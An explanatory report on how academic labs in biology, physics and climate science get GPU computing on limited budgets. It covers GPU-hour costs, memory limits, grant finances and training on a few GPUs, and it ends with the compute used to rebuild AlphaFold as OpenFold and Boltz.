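# How research groups in biology, physics and climate science get computing power on limited budgets

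## What research groups need GPUs for, and what their budgets can pay for

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at the same time. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images on screens, but they also suit machine learning, in which a program adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a body of data. Most of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers, and a GPU can do thousands of multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor (CPU). Biologists now use machine learning to predict the shapes of proteins, and climate scientists use it to forecast the weather. Physicists and chemists also use GPUs to run conventional simulations that involve no machine learning.

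Much scientific computing doesn't need a GPU. Unidata, a US programme that supports earth scientists with data and software, advised in *Why are GPUs Exciting for Machine Learning Research?* (2023) that many projects with fewer than a million data points and simple statistical models can do without one. In drug discovery, a modest group of CPUs can test in a few days how well about 250,000 to 300,000 compounds fit a protein, according to *Molecular docking and dynamics in protein serine/threonine kinase drug discovery*. Research groups need GPUs for four heavier kinds of work: inference, fine-tuning, pre-training and simulation. This work is usually measured in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so four GPUs running for a day use 96 GPU-hours.

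### Four kinds of job

Inference means running a trained model to get predictions. A single prediction usually takes little computing time. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports a time of about a minute for a chain of 384 amino acids on a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2017. Computing time adds up when a group needs thousands of predictions. *PPIscreenML is a method for structure-based screening of protein-protein interactions using AlphaFold* used about 7,700 GPU-hours of AlphaFold predictions to develop a program that separates pairs of proteins that bind from pairs that do not.

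Testing every pair of proteins in a genome takes even more computing, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of proteins. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with a very small genome, has 113,050 possible pairs. *SpatialPPIv2* reports that the newer AlphaFold 3 takes 23 minutes on average to predict one protein complex on a machine with four H100s, a much faster NVIDIA chip. At that rate, the bacterium's pairs would take about five years, though storing intermediate results could save some of that time. *Predicting the protein interaction landscape of a free-living bacterium with pooled-AlphaFold3* (2026) covered them in 2,027 jobs by putting many proteins into each one, which also roughly halved the inference time.

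Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model*, Dinh, Jang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ESM2, a family of models trained on protein sequences, to predict which mutations are harmful. The 3-billion-parameter version took about 18 hours on one H100, and a version with 35 million parameters took 35 minutes. In *Fine-tuning protein language models unlocks the potential of underrepresented viral proteomes*, Sawhney, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) adapted three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to viral proteins, which are sparse in public databases. Most of their runs took 100 to 150 hours on a single workstation GPU. A laboratory with one good GPU can do this kind of work if it can wait about a week.

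Pre-training, which means training a model from scratch on a large dataset, takes far more GPU time. *AION-1* (Parker, Lanusse and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of astronomy models trained on more than 200 million observations of stars, galaxies and quasars. The smallest took a day and a half on 64 H100s, or about 2,300 GPU-hours, and the largest took three and a half days on 288 H100s, or about 24,000 GPU-hours. The largest version of PlantCAD2, a model of plant DNA, has less than a quarter as many parameters as the largest AION-1 model, but training it took about 28 days on 64 H100s, or 43,000 GPU-hours (Zhai and colleagues, 2026). Parameter count alone is therefore a poor guide to cost, which also depends on how much data the model reads and how long each example is. These figures cover only the final runs, not the trials before them. Zhai and colleagues thank a US Department of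 Agriculture computing network, a supercomputing centre in Texas and the company MosaicML for the machines.

A simulation calculates how a physical system changes over time, using the forces within it. Raza, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular Modeling and Molecular Dynamics Simulation*, studied how easily two small molecules pass through the protein shell of a bacterial compartment. Their program advanced time by two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) per step, so 250 nanoseconds took 125 million steps, each of which recalculated the forces on some 10 million atoms. Simulating 100 nanoseconds this way takes a month or two on one server. They also estimated the same quantity by running many linked simulations of a small piece of the shell side by side. This took 128 A100s (the generation before the H100) about a day per molecule, or roughly 3,000 GPU-hours. The two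 estimates differed by a factor of several hundred, which a group that could afford only one method would not have discovered.

The table compares these jobs with the capacity of four GPUs, about the number a typical academic AI researcher could use at once, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The last row is the largest ESM2 model (15 billion parameters), which Sawhney and colleagues mention for comparison.

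| Job | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter protein model (Dinh and colleagues) | 18 | Less than a day |
| Simulating the passage of one molecule (Raza and colleagues) | 3,000 | One month |
| AlphaFold 2 predictions for PPIscreenML | 7,700 | Eleven weeks |
| Pre-training the largest AION-1 (Parker and colleagues) | 24,000 | Eight months |
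| Pre-training the largest PlantCAD2 | 43,000 | Fifteen months |
| Pre-training the largest ESM2 (Sawhney and colleagues) | 740,000 | Twenty-one years |

The figures in the right-hand column are optimistic because they assume that the GPUs never stop, that nobody else in the group wants them and, most importantly, that each job fits on four GPUs. The rows are only roughly comparable, because a V100 does much less arithmetic in an hour than an H100.

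### Why memory runs out before speed

A GPU has its own memory, separate from the computer's main memory, and a program runs fast only while its data are there. Workstation and data-centre cards have between 8 and 288 gigabytes (GB). Researchers usually check first whether a new model fits in a GPU's memory, because a program that runs out of memory stops with an error, while a slow chip only delays the result.

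Running a model takes the least room. At the usual 16-bit precision each parameter occupies two bytes, so a model of one billion parameters takes up 2 GB. Training takes far more, because the program has to keep several other numbers for every parameter. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving memory in training, gives the standard count for Adam, the most common optimiser (the procedure that decides how far to move each parameter at each step). *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) breaks the count down as follows:

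- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, in 16-bit form
- 2 bytes for its gradient, which shows in which direction and how strongly to change it
- 4 bytes for a more exact 32-bit copy, since a 16-bit number would round the smallest changes away
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past gradients that Adam keeps, at 4 bytes each

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with one billion parameters needs 16 GB. This total excludes the intermediate results, which are the outputs of every layer for every example being processed. The program stores them to calculate the gradients, and they can take up as much memory again or more. *ZeRO* gives the example of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its parameters take up only 3 GB and the full total is 24 GB, but the standard software of the time could not train it on a 32 GB card. By the same arithmetic, a protein model with 3 billion parameters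 fills a 48 GB card before the program stores any intermediate results.

Fine-tuning can avoid much of this by leaving most parameters fixed, since fixed parameters need no gradients or averages. Dinh and colleagues trained only 85 million of their model's 3 billion parameters, which cuts the memory for gradients and averages to about a gigabyte. Their run still peaked at about 77 GB, presumably because of intermediate results and working space. Sawhney and colleagues fitted the same ESM2 model into 42 GB with different settings. Whether a job fits therefore depends a good deal on choices that newcomers may not know about.

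Inference can also run out of GPU memory. AlphaFold 2's memory use grows roughly with the square of a protein's length, and a V100 with 16 GB can handle chains of up to about 1,300 amino acids. When Google DeepMind predicted the shapes of nearly all human proteins, it used two GPUs for each chain of 1,401 to 2,000 amino acids and four for each chain of 2,001 to 2,700. The whole run took 930 GPU-days, or about 22,000 GPU-hours. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021), the proteins shorter than 1,400 amino acids would have taken only about 250 GPU-days, so the longer ones accounted for nearly three quarters of the total.

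A group can make do with less GPU memory if it accepts slower training, up to a point. Schmirler, Heinzinger and Rost (2024), in *Fine-tuning protein language models boosts predictions across diverse tasks*, fine-tuned most of the protein models they tried on old cards with as little as 8 GB of memory. They used lower precision, fed in one protein at a time and moved part of the data to the computer's main memory. The last two measures slowed training.

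### Double precision

Simulation groups often need double precision, which is arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, accurate to about sixteen digits. With less precision, rounding errors can build up over millions of operations and spoil the result. Most machine learning works well with 16 bits or fewer, and chip makers have designed for that larger market. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) observes that built-in double-precision speed no longer rises with each generation of NVIDIA chips, and argues that scientists should emulate double precision in software with large numbers of 8-bit operations.

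*Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) compared two recent NVIDIA chips, the B200 and the newer B300, on the programs a university computing centre usually runs. The B200 is rated at about 37 trillion double-precision operations a second and the B300 at about 1.25 trillion. The main step of Quantum ESPRESSO, which calculates the behaviour of electrons in materials, ran 16 times slower on the B300. GROMACS, which simulates the motion of molecules in single precision, ran equally well on both. Training the machine-learning weather model Pangu-Weather was also eight times slower on the B300, but the model's many small operations and software that NVIDIA had yet to tune are more likely causes than slow double-precision arithmetic. A materials physicist and a molecular biologist who pool their money for one machine may want different chips, and the newest could be the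 wrong choice for both.

### How a laboratory's money works

Most of a research group's money comes from grants, each a fixed sum for a named project over a fixed term, commonly three to five years. The head of the group usually draws up the budget many months before any money arrives, so a sum that looked sufficient in 2025 bought less after server prices rose in 2026.

Equipment and running costs are separate kinds of spending in a grant. A server is equipment, so the group pays for it once and can keep using it after the grant ends. Rented computers, repairs and salaries are running costs, and the money for them stops with the grant. Hardware bought for a three-year project may well work for six years, but the grant won't pay for repairs after the third.

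The university then adds a percentage to the project's direct costs. This charge, called indirect costs or overhead, pays for buildings, administration and shared services. At a rate of 50 per cent, $10,000 of running costs uses $15,000 of the award. The usual formula for US federal grants excludes large equipment purchases, so buying GPUs can carry much less overhead than renting the same GPU-hours.

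That overhead should pay for power and cooling, but in practice the money goes to the university, and a department that designed its rooms for freezers and desks may have nowhere to put a large server. Zand and colleagues give the maximum draw of a B300 as 1,100 watts. Eight of them, the usual number in one server, draw 8.8 kilowatts, several times what an ordinary American wall circuit can supply. They give off about as much heat as six domestic fan heaters. At the average US price that Raza and colleagues use, 12.68 cents per kilowatt-hour, running them at full load for a year would cost close to $9,800 before any cooling. The electricity for a single job is a minor expense, which Raza and colleagues put at under $200 per molecule.

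Staff are harder to find money for than electricity. Installing software, managing accounts and replacing failed parts may take a few hours in most weeks for one server, and then several whole days without warning, which is too little work to justify a salary. Project grants mostly pay for people who carry out the project, and a biology department has few other posts for a system administrator, so students do the work. At a 2024 workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, AI researchers described graduate students who kept failing machines running and upgraded software libraries at the expense of their research (Gil and Jha, 2024, *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*). Those students had chosen to study computing, but in a biology group the job goes to the biologist most willing to do it. Even installing NVIDIA's drivers is "not for the faint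 of heart", according to Unidata.

The group also loses that student's knowledge when the student leaves. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) notes that academic software and models often stop working after their developers leave or the funding ends. It recommends that grants include equipment or computing time from the start.

### The routes to hardware

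A group that needs more GPU-hours than it has can go about it in five ways:

- It can buy a workstation or server and run the machine itself.
- It can rent GPUs by the hour or by contract from a company, an arrangement known as the commercial cloud.
- It can share a campus cluster, a set of computers that a network links together and that many groups use through one queue of jobs.
- It can reuse old GPUs that others have retired, or run its jobs on machines that would otherwise stand idle.
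- It can apply for an allocation, an amount of time on a shared machine, often a national one, that the operator grants to a particular project.

Many groups use both their own GPUs and a campus cluster. According to Gil and Jha, researchers commonly try out a method on the laboratory's GPUs and move to the cluster when the method needs more than those GPUs can provide.

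## What a group with a few GPUs can train

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a study from Brown University, tested whether academic researchers can pre-train models. Academics commonly assume they can't, because the best-known models come from companies with thousands of GPUs. The team asked academic AI researchers which GPUs they could use, then estimated how long several well-known models would take to train on similar hardware.

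### What AI researchers can use

The survey behind the four-GPU figure in the previous section ran for three weeks in April 2024. Khandelwal and colleagues spread it by word of mouth, on Twitter and in academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions in several countries replied, about 60 per cent of them PhD students. The questions were about what one person or project could use, not what a whole department owned. With so few volunteers, the percentages are rough.

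The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The most common cards were the RTX 3090 (a gaming card with 24 GB of memory), the A6000 (a workstation card with 48 GB) and the 80 GB version of the A100. Only a tenth of respondents could use H100s, the newest cards at the time. One professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster.

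About 85 per cent of respondents had no money for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their access at three out of five or lower, where three meant they could run many but not all of the experiments they wanted. One respondent reported waiting two or three days for GPUs, and another said waits grew much longer before deadlines. 41 per cent said their institution's cluster could not run one job across several machines, which usually limits a job to eight GPUs. Most respondents used their GPUs for fine-tuning, inference and training small models. Only 17 per cent pre-trained anything larger, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters.

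The range seems to have changed only moderately since then. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) tracks the GPUs reported in papers at three leading language processing conferences. By 2025, the A100 was the most common GPU. The share of papers using a single GPU had fallen and the share using 3 to 16 had risen, but papers using more than 32 were still rare. However, many papers don't list their hardware, and company researchers also publish at these conferences.

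### Pythia-1B on four GPUs

Khandelwal and colleagues timed seven language models and two image models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested them on the three common cards and the H100, using one, two, four or eight GPUs of each type. They tried up to 22 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and hardware, nearly 3,000 in all. The tests took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

The researchers estimated training times without training any model to the end. For each combination, they found the largest batch size (the number of examples a GPU processes at once) that fitted in memory, timed a few passes, and multiplied the time per pass by the number of steps in the original training. They kept the original training recipe and left out any shortcut that might change the finished model.

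Khandelwal and colleagues' main example is Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) as part of a family of models for studying how language models learn (*Pythia*, 2023). They used 64 A100 GPUs for about three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four A100s could train the same model in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. That reduces GPU time by a factor of about 2.7, a little less than the threefold reduction they claim. The reduction is slightly larger if we use Biderman and colleagues' own total of 4,830 GPU-hours, or 201 GPU-days.

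Four GPUs can do the same training as 64 because the work doesn't all have to be done at once. Pythia's training procedure adjusts the model's parameters once for every 1,024 passages of text. Sixty-four GPUs can process these in one round of 16 passages each. Four GPUs need 16 rounds, adding up the gradients as they go, and then make the same adjustment.

This explains why the job is possible, but not why it took fewer GPU-days. With default settings, four A100s would have needed 41 days, and better settings cut that to 18. The cards also had twice the memory of the original ones, the software was newer, and all four GPUs were in one machine, so no data had to travel between machines.

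Even so, 18 days is probably too optimistic. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, training Pythia-1B takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and an A100 is rated at 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training would take 71 GPU-days at full rated speed, so an estimate of 72 GPU-days leaves almost no time for moving data or updating parameters. The original run achieved roughly a third of the rated speed.

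A later study that retrained Pythia models also suggests that training takes longer than Khandelwal and colleagues estimated. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports about 2,730 A100-hours, or 114 GPU-days, for the 410-million-parameter version, apparently for one full run. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated about 50 GPU-days. If the same ratio holds for Pythia-1B, a group with four A100s would need about six weeks. That is still feasible for a group that owns its GPUs, but much harder for one that has them for only a few days at a time.

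The table gives the estimates for four GPUs of each type, in days.

| Model | RTX 3090 | A6000 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 35 | 26 | 12 | 6 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 77 | 40 | 18 | 8 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 485 | 150 | 71 | 31 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 819 | 170 | 69 |

On the cheaper cards, training times rise steeply above a billion parameters because the larger models no longer fit easily in memory and require slower methods. Training time depends as much on the amount of text as on the size of the model. The language model OLMo-1B is about the same size as Pythia-1B but was trained on ten times as many tokens, so training it would take roughly ten times as long.

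### Methods that save time or memory

Three of the methods that Khandelwal and colleagues tested speed up training at almost no cost, and they left these on wherever the software allowed:

- **Compilation** turns the researcher's program into low-level code that suits the GPU. It takes a few minutes at the start of a run and saves no memory.
- **Faster attention code** speeds up the step in which a language model compares each token with the others in the passage. The usual code stores a table of all these comparisons, which grows with the square of the passage's length. A program called FlashAttention works through the comparisons in small blocks and never stores the whole table. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the gain at two to four times the speed for this step.
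- **Shortened multiplication** ignores the last 13 bits of 32-bit numbers when the GPU multiplies them. It needs a card from 2020 or later, and Khandelwal and colleagues report that it does not affect how well the model learns.

Three other methods save memory but can take extra time. The first is to recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions layer by layer, and a backward pass, in which the program works back through the layers to calculate the gradients. The program stores the forward-pass results of only some layers and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this saves about 60 per cent of the memory for intermediate results and adds about a third to the computing. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much work as a forward pass, so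 repeating the forward pass turns three units of work into four.

A group with several GPUs can also split the model's numbers between them. Ordinarily every GPU holds a full copy, which takes the 16 bytes per parameter described in the previous section. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out the three stages of splitting. With four GPUs they work out as follows:

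| What the GPUs split | Bytes per parameter on each GPU |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 |
| The optimiser's numbers (the 32-bit copy and the two averages) | 7 |
| The optimiser's numbers and the gradients | 5.5 |
| Everything, including the parameters | 4 |

Splitting slows training because the GPUs have to exchange data. The delay is longest in the last stage, when each GPU has to fetch every layer's parameters from the others. Splitting only the optimiser's numbers adds much less delay, and it was the only memory-saving method used in the fastest setup for Pythia-1B on four A100s. It freed about 9 GB on each card. Each of the four processed batches of 16 passages, compared with 8 on a single A100. This setup didn't use compilation because the splitting software was incompatible with it.

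The slowest method is offloading, which moves some of the numbers to the computer's ordinary memory. Ordinary memory is cheap and plentiful, but its link to the GPU is slow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that moving the optimiser's numbers there halves the GPU memory needed and makes training two to three times slower. In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, the fastest workable setup for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia on one A6000 used offloading and would have taken 934 days. With a second A6000, the model fitted without offloading and the estimate fell to 292 days, less than a third of the time.

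Memory-saving methods sometimes made training faster, because the program could use the freed memory for larger batches. The right choice depended on the model and the hardware. When several GPUs shared the work, the best combination of methods for the Pythia models was on average 2.3 times as fast as the middling one. The middling one was 1.7 times slower than using no memory-saving method. On a single GPU, these methods only slowed training, so they were worth using only when the model would not otherwise fit in memory. Trying every combination takes a few hours for each model and type of machine, which is worthwhile before a run of several weeks.

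Offloading has improved a good deal since 2024. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps all the parameters in ordinary memory and sends them to the GPU one layer at a time, loading the next layer while the GPU works on the current one. It trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on a single RTX 3090 and needed about 104 GB of ordinary memory, while the older method used for comparison ran out of memory. *OOM* (2026) describes a related system that trains a 122-billion-parameter model on four H100s, though this type of model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

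These programs remove much of the memory problem, but a small GPU is still slow. On the RTX 3090, Yuan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 768 tokens a second. At that speed, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes less than four hours, but pre-training on the 300 billion tokens used for Pythia would take more than 12 years. Better offloading therefore mainly helps groups that want to fine-tune an existing large model.

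### Price against training time

Khandelwal and colleagues also compared machines by price and how fast they could train Pythia-1B. Their prices date from September 2024, when an RTX 3090 cost $1,300 second-hand, an A6000 $4,800, an A100 $19,000 and an H100 $30,000. The figures below include the rest of the computer.

| Machine | Price | Estimated days for Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Two RTX 3090s | $4,000 | 109 |
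| Eight RTX 3090s | $21,000 | 30 |
| Two H100s | $60,000 | 16 |
| Four A100s | $85,000 | 18 |
| Four H100s | $130,000 | 8 |
| Eight A100s | $160,000 | 9 |
| Eight H100s | $250,000 | 4 |

At those prices, two H100s were a better buy for this job than four A100s. They cost $25,000 less and finished slightly sooner, although they had half as much memory in total. This comparison is more practical than the one behind the paper's title, between four H100s and two RTX 3090s.

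Khandelwal and colleagues also spread the price of each machine over five years of constant use. On that basis, one training run costs about $800 on A100s and $600 on H100s. By the same arithmetic, it costs about $350 on eight RTX 3090s and $240 on two, before electricity, which adds more to the cost of a run on a slower machine. The cheapest option suits a group that can wait, but not a student who needs five runs for a thesis chapter, because each takes 109 days.

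The times and prices are for slightly different machines. The A100s and H100s in the tests were in servers with fast links between all eight GPUs, but the price for two H100s is based on an ordinary desktop computer. A pair in a desktop would probably be somewhat slower than the test times suggest. The prices are also two years old, so a group choosing a machine now would need new quotes.

### Scientists outside computing

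None of the nine models predicts protein structures or the weather, and the results may not carry over to models that do. The two image models gained less from the memory-saving methods than the Pythia models did, because they needed less memory to begin with. The tests also used random data that were ready for the GPU, whereas GPUs training on microscope images or climate records may spend time waiting for files. Still, some scientific models need similar amounts of computing to those tested. The smallest AION-1 astronomy model took about 2,300 GPU-hours on H100s, which would be 24 days on four of them.

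Physicists use similar hardware. *Strategic White Paper on AI Infrastructure for Particle, Nuclear, and Astroparticle Physics* (Caron, Ipp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey that received 137 replies between July and November 2024, mostly from Europe. Most of the respondents' applications ran on one GPU or on a single machine with up to eight, and only about 15 per cent of users needed several machines. Their models were mostly small or at the trial stage. They named access to computing as one of their most pressing problems, and 76 per cent thought a large shared GPU facility would significantly help their research. But when they failed to reproduce someone else's results, they mainly blamed poor documentation and software that didn't work, and only 16 per cent gave a shortage of computing as the main reason.

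Many university researchers don't use GPUs. Giordani, Xu and colleagues interviewed 106 Princeton researchers for *Revisiting Computation for Research*, mostly from late 2022 to early 2023, and a third used GPUs. Nearly half of the sample came from the heaviest users of Princeton's clusters, so the share across the university may well have been lower.

Medical researchers describe a wider set of obstacles. Rose summarises a survey of faculty at the University of Pennsylvania's Perelman School of Medicine in *Understanding the Future of Research Computing at PSOM*. Faculty said GPUs were expensive, especially for small or new laboratories, and that memory limits, outdated systems and job quotas also made it hard to run the analyses they needed. Laboratories still handled data mainly on desktop computers and local servers, and many expected their computing and storage needs to at least double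 within three to five years. The summary does not give the number of respondents, so it is better evidence of what the problems are than of how many people have them.

Some of these problems have little to do with the number of GPUs. The Pennsylvania faculty did not always know where to go for help and had trouble getting new laboratory members started. About 185 faculty and 50 postdoctoral and associate researchers answered a survey for Columbia University's *Committee on Research Computing and Data Infrastructure* (2024). Researchers there reported similar problems, including queues, time limits on big jobs and a lack of training and expert help. Many wanted to do more with AI but lacked both the GPUs and the expertise. A group in that position is unlikely to find the fastest of 22 combinations of settings without help.

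Medical groups also have to keep patient records on systems that meet US health privacy rules. For this reason, many of the Pennsylvania faculty wanted to run language models on the school's own secure machines. A group can't use a cheap or idle GPU elsewhere to process these records if the rules don't allow the data to go there.

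## Biology: rebuilding AlphaFold outside Google DeepMind

AlphaFold 2 has about 93 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as the language model Pythia-1B, but training it took far more hardware than most laboratories have. Google DeepMind used 128 cores of the TPU v3, a machine-learning chip that Google designs for its own data centres. According to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the first stage took about a week and a second stage, on longer pieces of protein, took another four days, for a total of about 34,000 core-hours for one model.

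DeepMind trained an initial model and used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 further proteins. It then trained AlphaFold from scratch on a mixture of these predictions and measured structures. DeepMind trained five versions from different random starting points, and the program keeps the prediction with the highest confidence score.

Training such a small model takes a lot of memory because its intermediate results are large. AlphaFold 2 works on a table with one entry for every pair of amino acids, and it updates each entry by going through every third amino acid. Memory use in training therefore grows with the cube of the protein's length. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) reports single arrays of 12 GB in the second stage of training, when the pieces of protein were only 384 amino acids long.

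### Why outsiders wanted to retrain it

DeepMind published the code for making predictions with AlphaFold but not the training code or the full training data. Biologists could predict structures, but they couldn't retrain the model for a new task or test changes to its design. DeepMind was able to retrain it on groups of proteins that bind to each other, producing AlphaFold-Multimer, which became the leading program for predicting protein complexes.

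Outsiders also had trouble finding out what the model had learned. Some proteins can switch between two very different shapes, and AlphaFold 2 sometimes predicts both. It might have learned how such proteins fold, or memorised the two shapes. To identify which structures were in the training data, *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* used the list that the OpenFold team had published for its own model, in place of one for AlphaFold 2. All of the shapes in question were on that list.

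Bryant and Noé ran a more direct test by retraining AlphaFold 2's network after removing the alternative shapes from the training data. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* reports that the new model predicted 57 per cent of the removed shapes correctly. The model did well on small and moderate changes of shape but consistently failed on proteins that switch folds.

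### OpenFold's 50,000 GPU-hours

Mohammed AlQuraishi's laboratory at Columbia University led the work on OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that anyone can train. The team trained it on 44 A100s with 40 GB of memory each, one piece of protein per GPU, and added up the gradients from three rounds to match DeepMind's batch size. The full training took about 50,000 GPU-hours, or 47 days of continuous running. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of AlphaFold 3 on different chips, reports costs equivalent to about $5.10 an hour for a rented A100 machine. At that price, OpenFold's training would cost about $255,000.

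One run at that price could use up most of a grant, but the team had help. Ahdritz and colleagues thank five organisations for computing: the Flatiron Institute, a private research institute in New York; OpenBioML, an open research community; the companies Stability AI and NVIDIA; and the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They also used a US Department of Energy supercomputing centre.

The team saved money by reusing DeepMind's work. Following DeepMind's original procedure would have required training one model just to predict extra structures for training a second. *OpenProteinSet* (2023), which describes the training data, calls the cost of this prohibitive. The team instead used the published AlphaFold 2 to predict about 270,000 structures, so OpenFold is not a fully independent replication.

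The two models are about equally accurate. On 90 protein segments from CASP15, a blind prediction contest held in 2022, OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, well within the margin of error. However, after training, the team found that a bug had removed the templates (known structures of related proteins) from about three quarters of the examples in the first stage. Another full run would have cost too much, so OpenFold still does worse than AlphaFold 2 on some tasks that depend on templates.

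### How much of the training was necessary

OpenFold reached about 90 per cent of its final accuracy after 1,500 GPU-hours, which is 3 per cent of the total, and 95 per cent after 2,500. Four A100s would take 16 days to reach the first level and 26 days to reach the second. Accuracy here means lDDT, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the distances between nearby amino acids match the real structure. The remaining 47,500 GPU-hours were still useful, because the model learns rarer structural features late and the second stage of training removes chemically impossible arrangements. But a group that wants to compare two designs may not need to finish training either.

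Ahdritz and colleagues used short runs to test how much data the model needs. With the full set of about 132,000 different protein chains, the model's score peaked at 0.83 after 20,000 training steps. With only 10,000 chains picked at random, it passed 0.81 after 7,000 steps. Even 1,000 chains gave 0.64, slightly above the first AlphaFold's median of 0.62 in the 2018 contest, though on different proteins.

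The variety of the training data mattered more than the quantity. A model trained on about 6,400 chains from a tenth of the known fold types did worse than one trained on 5,000 chains picked at random. With a twentieth of the fold types, the score on the standard test fell to 0.57, compared with 0.81 for a similar short run with all the available types. These results are somewhat encouraging for people who study molecules with few known structures, such as RNA. But all these models also received alignments, which are sets of related sequences from other species that contain a great deal of information about structure, so the results may not carry over to molecules that lack alignments.

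Short runs were unreliable at first. Of five test runs with DeepMind's original procedure, two improved late and one never improved. The team traced the problem to how the program limited very large errors early in training. After a small change, all 15 test runs improved quickly. For a group with a fixed allocation of computing time, this reliability may help more than a faster chip.

Other teams have made the full training faster, mainly by using more GPUs. *FastFold* (2022) cut the time from 11 days to 67 hours on a supercomputer with 512 A100s, but the cost fell by only 20 per cent. NVIDIA's *ScaleFold* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2024) cut the first stage from seven days to 10 hours with a system that can use 2,080 H100s, which would be about 21,000 GPU-hours if it used all of them. A laboratory with four GPUs gets a much smaller speed-up from these methods.

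### The AlphaFold 3 generation

AlphaFold 3, introduced in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. At first, outsiders could use it only through a free website for non-commercial work. DeepMind released the prediction code that November (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024, *Addendum*). The trained parameters have stricter terms, under which Google DeepMind decides who gets them and users must receive them directly from Google. A computing centre therefore can't simply install one copy for everybody. Japan's National Institute of Genetics, which runs shared computers for biologists, tells users in its *alphafold 3* guide to apply to DeepMind themselves.

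The training code for AlphaFold 3 was also missing, so academics again rebuilt the model. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) describe a version from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and two drug-discovery companies in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*. They trained it for 68,000 steps with 128 examples per step. AlphaFold 3 needed nearly 150,000 steps with 256 examples each, which they estimate took about four times the computing time.

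The OpenFold group followed the original recipe more closely. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report*, from March 2026, describes training for 155,000 steps on 256 H100s. *STORM* (2026) reports that this took 14 days, or 86,016 GPU-hours. That is a reasonable estimate of the GPU-hours needed to train AlphaFold 3 on the same chips. If that estimate is right, Boltz-1 probably took about 20,000 H100-hours.

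Preparing the data may have taken even more computing time than training. The team used the first OpenFold to predict two structures for each of 13 million proteins. Even at 15 seconds per prediction, that would take about 108,000 GPU-hours. The team has published the results, so other groups don't have to repeat the work.

Boltz-2 followed in 2025, with co-authors from Valence Labs and the drug-discovery company Recursion. The training code is public, but many details of the running time are not. *STORM* estimates that training took about 33,000 H100-hours, by scaling OpenFold3's GPU-hours to the smaller number of structures in Boltz-2's data. The estimate is very rough, as *STORM* stresses, because a model can go through a small dataset many times.

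Companies and large institutions again supplied much of the hardware. The OpenFold3 Team acknowledges computing support from the drug companies Novo Nordisk and Absci, the Danish supercomputer Gefion, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the University of Bristol. Drug companies have an interest in a model they can use freely. The OpenFold Consortium releases OpenFold3's software under the Apache 2.0 licence, and Boltz-1 has the similar MIT licence. Both let anyone change the software and use it commercially. Boltz-2 (Passaro, Corso and colleagues, 2025) also has a permissive licence.

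None of these models fully matches AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1 was within the margin of error of it on proteins that bind to each other or to small molecules, but AlphaFold 3 was slightly ahead overall. Boltz-2 is a little behind AlphaFold 3, most clearly on antibodies. OpenFold3-preview2 is about level with AlphaFold 3 on single proteins but trails it on antibodies and small molecules. It trails on small molecules partly because it often produces a good structure but doesn't rank it first. The OpenFold Consortium has made antibodies a priority for 2026.

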